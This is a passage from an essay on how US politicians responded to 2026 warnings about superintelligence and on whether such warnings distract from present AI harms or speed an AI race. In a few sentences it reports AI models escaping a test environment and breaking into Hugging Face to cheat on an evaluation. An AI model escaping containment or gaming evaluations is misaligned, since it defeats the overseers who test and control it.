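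The election explains the partisan pattern better than it explains the timing. It gave Democrats a reason to accuse Republican leaders of inaction, and all 107 signers of the letter to Johnson were Democrats. But the election date had been known for years, and the election does not explain why the statements came in that particular week or why Luna joined in. Members interested only in votes would also have lost interest after 3 November, yet a Republican put her name to the strictest of the three December bills.

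Press coverage spread the warning, and Axios interviewed Coxon and followed the story closely. Its November report drew on more than two dozen sources rather than Coxon alone, and they described actual test results. Yet the follow-up article names four senators calling for immediate action, while dozens of members had issued statements within three days of Coxon's post. This suggests that a named person who had suffered consequences for speaking affected members in a way that anonymous sources did not. The comparison is weak, because the November report appeared two days before Thanksgiving and during the Nvidia affair, and a second alarm is less surprising than the first.

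In the most likely account, the break-in made the danger believable, Coxon gave members a person and a quotation to respond to, and the approaching election determined which party responded most.

### Problems, proposals and politics

In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was the strongest of the three in September. Members had a dramatic event, an incident with a known victim, and a warning that the companies did not dispute. But they disagreed about what kind of problem it was. Sanders saw it as machines escaping human control and Johnson saw it as the risk of losing to China, and a measure that addressed the first might worsen the second.

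Congress had proposals, but few were ready for a vote. The kill-switch bill was modest and bipartisan. The ban on superintelligence contained definitions that would take months to debate, and the Senate negotiators never published the compromise that might have drawn the most votes. This fits Cairney and Zahariadis's point that a remedy has to exist before officials turn to a problem. The strongest texts appeared in December, after the House had left to campaign and returned.

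Emergency action lacked enough political support. The speaker controlled the House's schedule and opposed such action, the president dismissed the danger, and many Democrats expected to have more power in four months. A few offices had superintelligence on their own agendas, with staff and draft texts, but it was not on the agenda of Congress as a whole because nobody who controlled the calendar had set a date for a decision.

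The political stream will change only in part on 3 January. Democrats will control the calendar but will have to choose between AI safety, Nvidia and corruption, and Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House. The House Democrats cast 262 votes on Jeffries's nomination, so even a united party would need at least 28 Republicans, and the SAFE AI Act has only one. The bill would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, two years after Coxon resigned.

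## The argument that singularity talk distracts from present harms

Six days after Coxon left Anthropic, two writers objected that alarm about existential risk was drawing attention away from the damage AI already does. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She noted that tech executives' warnings came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Ball (2026) made the same complaint in his title, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

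The objection became common in the summer of 2023, after the first two open letters on AI risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that the idea of existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Timnit Gebru, the ethics researcher whom Google had dismissed, saw such talk as a diversion by people who were investing in AI. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also wanted attention to stay on current problems, so the argument has had supporters inside the industry as well as among its critics.

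The most detailed version for policymakers is a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, suggested that leaders ask whether concern about superintelligence was diverting resources from known problems, justifying costly policies, or shutting people out of the debate. Civil rights groups, for example, have little access to the National Security Council or the G7. Only the first of these worries is about distraction, and it depends on five premises:

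1. The public and officials can deal with only a few issues at a time.
2. Talk of superintelligence takes up some of their attention.
3. That attention would otherwise have gone to the present harms of AI.
4. Harms that get less attention get weaker policy.
5. The distant danger is too uncertain to justify this loss.

The first premise is hard to dispute. O'Shaughnessy writes that in theory policymakers could handle both kinds of risk, but that "limited attention, resources, and political capital often force prioritization". But the third premise doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a newspaper prints 1,000 articles a month, including 20 about AI, all on present harms. After a public warning about extinction, it cuts some sport or foreign news and prints 60 articles about AI, 20 on extinction and 40 on present harms. Present harms now make up two-thirds of the AI coverage instead of all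 of it, but the number of articles about them has doubled.

The claim that singularity talk distracts from present harms can mean that voters worry less about those harms, that legislators spend less time on them, or that funders give less money to research on them. A parliament could spend a month on superintelligence while its voters went on worrying about their jobs, so evidence about one effect is little help in judging the other two.

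### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

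The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating. The June study repeated the main measures from the two earlier ones.

| Rating | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, possibly chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, possibly chance | +0.07, possibly chance |
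| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, possibly chance |

If stories about extinction distracted people, most of the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, and it did not reappear in the larger June study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers used a stricter standard, which the drop narrowly missed. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

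These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about whether such headlines draw attention away from those problems, because participants rated each danger separately and could give all of them the highest score, whereas a voter has one vote and a front page has room for one main story. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for three years. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich press release than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

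A comparison by Grunewald, who works in AI governance, comes closer to measuring attention. The comparison, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, covers Google searches before, during and after the spring of 2023, when existential risk suddenly became news. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and for most of the well-known critics and AI ethics organisations held steady or rose. Several critics gained Twitter followers faster than before.

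Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat fewer searches for "copyright" and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The method assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and Grunewald calls the evidence weak. Still, a large shift of attention away from present harms should have been visible in these data.

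Extinction may hold public attention less well than other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. This fits The Argument's finding that most voters who rank AI as a top issue do not expect extinction.

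Some writers also use the distant danger to draw attention to present harms. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* (September 2026) begins with the extinction warnings, then turns to the many other harms it expects from AI whether or not people die out. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats this as normal and advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are false. That advice goes too far, because the post's main evidence is Hoes and Gilardi's study, which covers only the public. The study's finding leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention, as the research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

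### What legislators wrote

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposed and enacted laws. They counted how many mentioned each of 24 risks and how many of those set out detailed measures against it. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | With detailed measures |
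|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Officials wrote about discrimination more than twice as often as about AI that pursues its own goals, and about privacy almost five times as often. They wrote little about environmental harm and worse jobs, which critics of the industry often raise. But they wrote just as little about AI that pursues its own goals, so that topic cannot have drawn much attention away from the other two.

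"Dangerous capabilities" appeared in more documents than discrimination did, and a critic could count it as a distant danger. That is partly right, because the category includes systems that copy themselves. But it also includes help with hacking and weapons, which worries officials who have no interest in superintelligence.

The count gives a major executive order the same weight as a minor bill, relies on an AI model to classify the texts, and leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. It also combines six years into one total, so it cannot show whether policymakers focused less on present harms after 2023. Answering that question requires looking at particular decisions.

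O'Shaughnessy's main American example was the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. These covered only models more powerful than any that then existed, so they hardly applied to products already on sale. He also thought Sam Altman avoided hard questions in the Senate about privacy and copyright by talking about future systems. Both are reasonable examples of officials overlooking present problems. But President Biden's executive order, which followed the next month, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as safety tests of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

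California's record in 2024 points the same way. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Among his reasons was that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might do as much damage. Here the distant danger lost to the present one. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, but the bills and the veto are public record.)

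Discussion of existential risk can crowd present harms out of a meeting more easily than out of a law, because a meeting has a fixed length. By Grunewald's count, three of the four discussions of risk at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit were about dangers connected with existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That may be true, but those bodies did not have the attention that 28 governments were giving the summit.

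In Washington in September 2026, discussion of superintelligence did not obviously take time away from present harms. The only AI-related bill that House leaders planned for the week of Lennard's article was about data centres, and the main hearings that followed were about Nvidia's chips, which have little to do with either side of this argument.

A federal law on catastrophic risk could draw attention away from present harms, but it could also weaken protection against them directly by overriding state laws. The Senate's September draft could have removed state rules on discrimination if it had passed and had overridden state AI laws broadly enough. The three detailed bills of December avoid this problem.

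### The European code

The AI Act does not fit the argument well, although Europe provides the clearest case of present harms being displaced from a rule. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act already set strict rules for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, partly to prevent discrimination. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators kept these rules and added others for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The rules for general-purpose models took effect first, however.

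The change came in the code of practice, which explains how providers of general-purpose models can comply. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess "systemic" risks, and its preamble gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticizes the March 2025 draft for putting all three on an optional list. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, providers had to assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

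A company that followed this draft would have had to check whether its model might escape human control, but checking whether it discriminated would have been optional. This is what we would expect if premise 3 were true. It is less certain that talk of superintelligence was the cause, because the drafters' reason seems to have been legal. They read the Act as covering only risks that arise from a model's unusually high capabilities, which would exclude discrimination because a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. CDT, a digital rights organisation, considers this reading too narrow. Years of talk about superintelligence may have made the reading seem natural to the drafters, but so might a wish to spare companies work.

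The practical effect was also limited. The European Commission says this part of the code is relevant to only a small number of providers, and employers who use AI to choose between applicants fall under the Act's separate rules on hiring. Critics of the draft also won some concessions. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, as saying that the final code included important provisions on fundamental rights. But he and several colleagues accused the Commission of allowing late changes that weakened risk assessment and public transparency.

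### Where research money goes

The evidence on funding is the most limited. Grunewald checked grants to three organisations that work on present harms and found no sign that they were losing support. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures end within months of the first open letters, and grants take a long time to approve, so the figures rule out only an immediate collapse in funding.

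Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute for work on existential risk. Such a gift takes money from research on bias only if the donor would otherwise have funded that research. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI has to choose between the two kinds of work, but a donor who cares only about extinction might otherwise have paid for research on pandemics.

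*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that ethics and bias make up a far larger share of universities' cited research than of AI companies'. O'Shaughnessy reports that many companies were laying off their "responsible AI" teams in 2023. Neither finding shows that companies moved money from this work to superintelligence. Companies have a commercial reason to make the models they sell follow instructions, and they may cut ethics teams just to save money.

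Researchers with limited budgets sometimes have to choose which risks to work on. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive text from a model's training data. Someone worried about discrimination might make this a priority, while someone worried about loss of control might think it does nothing to reduce that risk.

### How strong the case for concern has to be

The fifth premise would matter even if nothing had yet been lost, because governments still have to decide how much to spend on a danger that may not be real. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and that many key inventions are still missing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people should now consider a near-term catastrophe less likely, because sixty years after Good's paper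 nobody has seen machines that improve themselves repeatedly or scheme against people, while AI has put people out of work and concentrated power.

That is fair reasoning, but the evidence has since changed. By the following summer, AI systems were doing a growing part of AI research, and two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. The paper relied on the absence of this kind of evidence, though these events are well short of an intelligence explosion.

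Thorstad makes a more careful case. He argues that the present level of international concern needs "a correspondingly strong argument" and that the leading one falls short. His target is Bostrom's idea that almost any goal would lead a capable machine to seek power. Thorstad separates three claims:

- Power would help a machine achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent machines will therefore seek power.
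- They will seek so much of it that people permanently lose control of their future.

Only the third claim describes an existential catastrophe, and the first does little to support it. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that machines will lack such restraint. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.

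A system's refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how it behaves when working on a task. The models that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation could probably have explained why break-ins are wrong. But cheating on an evaluation is a long way from seizing power over humanity, and Thorstad is right that someone has to argue for the steps in between.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) responds to an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". He puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already work this way. They examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts,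 by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Under that standard, anyone who wants to set the danger aside would need to have no more than about a 1 in 10 million chance of being wrong.

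The objection, as with Sunak's case for acting on an unlikely danger, is that a low threshold of probability would justify acting on every imagined disaster. Price replies that governments should rely on experts to filter such claims, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are not tiny. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures.

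This figure includes harm from people misusing AI as well as from machines acting alone, and catastrophic harm need not mean extinction. The same experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from false or misleading information at 12.8 per cent, so they separated distant catastrophes from minor present harms less sharply than the distraction argument does. The reply also depends on choosing the right experts. Ball thinks working in the AI industry makes people less reliable judges of its future, and most of the industry's leaders do have a financial interest in the subject.

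Price and Thorstad disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different decisions in mind. A doctor who sees a 1 per cent chance of cancer orders a scan but does not operate. Similarly, Price's principle is a good reason to fund research, tests of new models and people in government who understand the results. Much of this work is useful even if the danger is not real, as the White House council argued in 2016. Thorstad's demand for a strong argument has more force against measures that would sacrifice a great deal if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

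O'Shaughnessy's example of such a measure is a licence that companies would need to train an advanced model. It could shut out small firms and developers who give their models away, leaving the public with less competition even if superintelligence never came. But a government that waits for proof may introduce the licence too late.

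## The argument that singularity talk serves AI companies and speeds the race

Some critics make a graver charge than distraction. They argue that warnings about superintelligence enrich the companies that build it and bring it closer. The fullest version comes from James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes the prophecy of superintelligence as a strategy for power more than a warning about machines. The argument has five steps:

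1. To say that a technology could end or remake the world is to say that it is immensely powerful.
2. People who believe this give its makers money and standing.
3. Such talk also makes the technology look inevitable, so the only open question seems to be who will build it.
4. Governments then try to get it first.
5. The warning therefore hastens the event it warns of.

Singularity talk can serve AI companies even if nobody is lying. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believed what they said in September. Seymour borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Claims about the effects of these warnings therefore need different evidence from claims about the motives of the people who give them.

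### Does fear sell?

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, sums up the first two steps by joking that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. The technology critic Paris Marx similarly argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI agents generate press coverage and impress investors.

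Anthropic's sale of shares in the autumn of 2026 looks like a good test of this argument. The company told buyers about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing of 26 October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The founders wrote in an accompanying letter that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, for a total of $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17 per cent higher that day (DMNews, 2026, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*).

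The warning clearly didn't deter investors, but that doesn't mean it attracted them. Securities law required Anthropic to disclose its risks, and a long list helps to protect a company from lawsuits. The length of a risk section is also a poor guide to how frightening a company considers its product. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives 69,800 words for Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 for Meta's, but 50,400 for Quantinuum's, a quantum computing company that few people consider an existential threat. The founders' letter is better evidence for the first step, because no law required them to describe AI as a way "to harness cognition itself".

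Consumer advertising suggests that fear does not sell AI to the public. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If fear sold AI, companies would presumably use it in their advertisements. Investors may respond differently, since they are buying a share of future profits, and a machine that could take over the world could presumably take over an industry. But companies can claim that their AI is powerful without mentioning danger. Jensen Huang has long dismissed predictions of doom, and Nvidia still became the world's most valuable company in 2025. In the same year, Meta promised its users "personal superintelligence". Promising powerful AI probably does bring in money, but it is much less clear that warning of extinction brings in more.

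### How a forecast changes what it forecasts

The argument that claims of inevitability feed a race draws on the *sociology of expectations*, which studies how statements about the future affect what people do now. A forecast about a technology can affect whether anyone builds it. In 1998, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a possibility becomes an obligation. Engineers present something as an option, then promise it. Funders treat the promise as a requirement, and eventually everyone in the field feels they have to work on it. With Moore's law, for example, chip makers planned to double capacity every two years partly because they expected their competitors to do so, which helped keep the doubling going.

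Whole countries can also share a picture of a future that science and technology could bring, which their governments back with budgets and rules. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term *sociotechnical imaginaries* for these pictures in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in South Korea and the United States. South Korean leaders pictured nuclear power as a means of national development, while American officials presented the state as a responsible regulator that contained a potentially runaway technology. The American case fits poorly with the argument about AI, because a shared picture of danger there supported regulation.

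Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, applied both ideas to 14 official documents on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany, published between 2017 and 2021. They read the documents closely, grouped the recurring themes, and found that these formed much the same story in all four countries. In that story, AI is a revolution that will come whatever anyone does, a nation that falls behind will lose wealth and security, and the country needs strong leadership because nobody knows how things will turn out. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is inconsistent, since it is hard to see how leaders could steer a revolution that no one can influence.

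The four governments differed much more in what they wanted AI for:

| Country | How officials described the competition | What they wanted from AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI is "a new focus of international competition" | Social order, with systems that monitor the public and give early warning of trouble |
| United States | America must remain the global leader | A free market that makes industry and workers more productive |
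| France | The country must build on its areas of excellence | Human flourishing, for example through better medicine and clean transport |
| Germany | "The fast beat the slow" | Stronger manufacturing within ethical limits |

Once a government has announced such a plan and paid for it, companies and researchers come to depend on the money, and politicians lose face if they abandon it. Bareis and Katzenbach call this *lock-in*. They expect it to happen but don't measure it, because a close reading of strategy papers can't show what governments would have spent if they had told a different story.

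The study supports the idea that talk of inevitability and talk of a race occur together. But none of the shared themes requires machines more intelligent than people. Officials wrote about market share, ageing populations, factories and defence. They were describing a race years before the heads of AI companies signed a statement about extinction, so the race would probably have continued without those warnings.

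### Two papers from 2025

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked at the people who warn about AI and compared three texts: MIRI's statement of the problem, investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute Timnit Gebru founded to work on present harms. For each, they asked what future it described, who would win and lose, what part science played, and how much people could still change.

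They found determinism in all three. MIRI expects disaster and DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequality unless people follow their recommendations, while Andreessen expects abundance if markets are left alone. These conditions weaken the finding, because an outcome that depends on what people do is not inevitable. MIRI wants governments to build an international "off switch" for superintelligence, which would make no sense if its staff thought superintelligence inevitable. On this evidence, the third step describes company heads who say that AGI is coming regardless better than it describes the campaigners who want to stop it.

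One text per group is also a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. Their clearest policy example of racing language is President Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which called on America to "act decisively to retain global leadership". They attribute this language to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and to nationalists.

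*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted so long. Ordinary hype about a product rises and collapses within a few years because customers find out whether the product works. The paper uses the term *deep hype* for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which keep attracting attention and investment because nobody can check them in the present.

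Belsunces Gonçalves draws on statements by AI leaders to list nine uncertainties that keep the promises open. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Because the timing is uncertain, for example, AGI can seem close enough that investors have to act now, yet far enough off that nobody can accuse its promoters of failure. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a financial measure in place of a definition, agreeing to count AGI as achieved once it generated $100 billion in profit.

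Belsunces Gonçalves also describes how one person can sell both a danger and its remedy. Sam Altman's company Worldcoin offers a way to prove one's identity in a world full of AI, and his other company, OpenAI, is helping to create that world.

The theory treats hopeful and fearful statements, and short and long timelines, all as contributing to hype, so it is hard to think of anything an AI company head could say that would count against it. It also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. That assumption was disputed in 2025 and is weaker now, after a year in which AI systems solved famous problems in mathematics. The paper does not test whether the statements caused the investment, and it wrongly places the open letter of March 2023 six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May.

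### From risk to race in one memo

The danger of superintelligence can become a reason to hurry, and a short memo from Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, is an unusually clear example. *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?* (Sexton, 2025), published on 30 May, explains Good's intelligence explosion to policymakers and states two of its conclusions at the top: "Building superintelligence is risky. Letting China build it first is even riskier."

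Sexton argues that the singularity may be under way or imminent and that superintelligence is dangerous. But the campaign for a six-month pause failed, he says, and if American companies stopped work, companies in China and elsewhere "would gladly fill the vacuum" and might bring AI under authoritarian control. He concludes that America should keep its lead, and recommends that lawmakers advance AI development, protect people from "AI bias and related harms", and put AI to practical use.

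None of these recommendations deals with the danger Sexton started from. Protection against bias is worthwhile, but it would not help anyone control a superintelligence. Sexton uses the danger early in the memo to show how high the stakes are, then doesn't return to it. He is also thinking of two different dangers. It matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first if the main worry is that the wrong government will control it, but if the worry is that nobody will be able to control it, an American one is about as dangerous as a Chinese one. A month later, Mark Beall told Congress that America was in both kinds of race, and he wanted talks with Beijing about the second danger, an option Sexton doesn't discuss.

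The conclusion depends mostly on what one expects China to do. Suppose a government thinks that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. If it believes that China will go ahead regardless, stopping would leave the 10 per cent in place and give China the benefits in the other 90 per cent of cases, so the government carries on. If it believes that China would stop too, the same 10 per cent is a reason to negotiate. Now suppose an adviser persuades the government that the true figure is 50 per cent. A government that expects China to go ahead still carries on, while one that expects China to stop has an even better reason to seek a deal. (In practice a race probably also raises the risk, because people in a hurry take less care.)

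A warning therefore doesn't necessarily speed up a race by itself. It does so when the audience already believes that a rival can't be stopped, or when people who had not thought about superintelligence come away believing it is worth having. Sexton's memo suggests that many in Washington already held the first belief. He cites "broad agreement" among AI and national security specialists that America should keep up its momentum. The alarm of September 2026 also fits this account. Legislators who took Coxon seriously mostly proposed limits on AI, while Mike Johnson, who opposed emergency legislation, invoked the race with China.

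### Older than the companies

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls human extinction from AI a story that the AI industry has imposed. But the idea did not originate with the industry. Turing expected machines to take control, and Vinge discussed human extinction, decades before OpenAI existed.

But the age of the warnings also provides the argument's best historical evidence. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Former OpenAI executives then founded Anthropic, and wrote to investors that they had done so "in large part" to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. In both cases, people who feared a race responded by entering it. O'Sullivan summarizes their reasoning as "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". As Seymour describes it, they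 reasoned that if conscientious people didn't build the technology with proper safeguards, worse people would build it without them.

It is harder to say how much this sped up the race. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so somebody would probably have built such models anyway. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off the commercial rush, and OpenAI might not have existed without the fear of DeepMind. This is a stronger case for the fifth step than anything in the government strategies, but it involves a few founders and donors, not a public campaign. They took a warning seriously and drew a conclusion from it that most of the people who gave the warning now regret or reject.

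Another objection is that AI companies have often fought the rules that would follow if governments believed the warnings. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence helps companies escape oversight, but he also observes that President Biden's executive order placed its strongest obligations on the developers of the largest models. If the warnings were meant to avoid regulation, they failed in that case. Still, a company may enjoy the prestige of a world-changing product while resisting the costs of controlling it. Its opposition to rules is mainly evidence against the theory that it issues warnings to obtain rules that would burden smaller competitors.

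Some people have also given up or risked money to give their warnings. Coxon gave up his shares about ten weeks before they would have traded on the stock market. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. The private fears that Axios reported in November are further evidence of sincerity, because employees would presumably be calmer in private if the public warnings were only marketing. The warnings may still have a commercial effect, and Serazio counts Coxon's post as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

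A claim can also be both profitable and true, as when smoke alarm makers warn about fires. Serazio acknowledges that the risks can be as real as the rewards. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic, even though they suspect that Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown. A financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check. An executive's forecast that AI will soon surpass humanity is not evidence of this kind, but the break-in at Hugging Face is, because the victim was another company.

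### Doubt as a political tool

AI companies could also profit from the opposite message, that superintelligence is a fantasy or perfectly safe. The risk researcher Seth Baum examined this possibility in 2018. He distinguished doubt voiced to understand a question better from doubt voiced for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation, and acknowledged that one statement can do both. His main precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s tried to keep governments from acting by promoting the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. Fossil fuel companies later used the same method on acid rain and global warming.

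Baum found only hints of this in AI. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and a survey of 45 projects to build AGI had found only two that dismissed the risks. But he thought that organised doubt could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco:

- The people who know most about the technology are often the people who build it, as if tobacco growers had done the research on cancer.
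- Many computer scientists honestly doubted superintelligence after the field's earlier disappointments, so a company could quote them without paying anyone.
- Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question.
- Some of the companies own the search engines and social networks where people get their information.

Baum also foresaw the behaviour that O'Sullivan describes. He suggested that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

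Since then, the most prominent political doubter may be David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. After Coxon's resignation, Sacks said that "this is becoming a panic" and that it was up to developers to make their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation.

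Sacks's statements only partly resemble the tobacco strategy. Both support leaving an industry alone, but the tobacco companies disputed the evidence about cancer, whereas Sacks's remarks about Coxon questioned the motives behind the warning. The industry's critics on the left also question motives, and Sacks and Seymour both think alarm about extinction serves the big AI companies. Sacks concludes that the government should keep out, while O'Sullivan wants more democratic control, so the argument about who profits can support either policy.

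In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, an article on a conservative news site, Bolt (2026) relays Sacks's question of why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others, while an agreement among competitors might break competition law. Governments could solve both problems. But the risk of losing customers and staff is also the companies' reason for racing, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is a real constraint and when it is an excuse.

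As Baum's account would predict, the campaigner Tyler Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons for wanting AI unregulated promoted the online attacks on people who warn about it. He concedes that well-funded groups also spread the warnings. Even if he is right about who amplified the attacks, many of the people who joined in may have meant what they said. The advertisements against Alex Bores, which were about immigration, suggest that opponents of regulation don't always need to dispute the danger.

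Better proof would resemble the evidence against ExxonMobil, whose own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity cast doubt on it. To make the same case against an AI company, an investigator would need internal documents in which its researchers describe a danger that its lobbyists deny.
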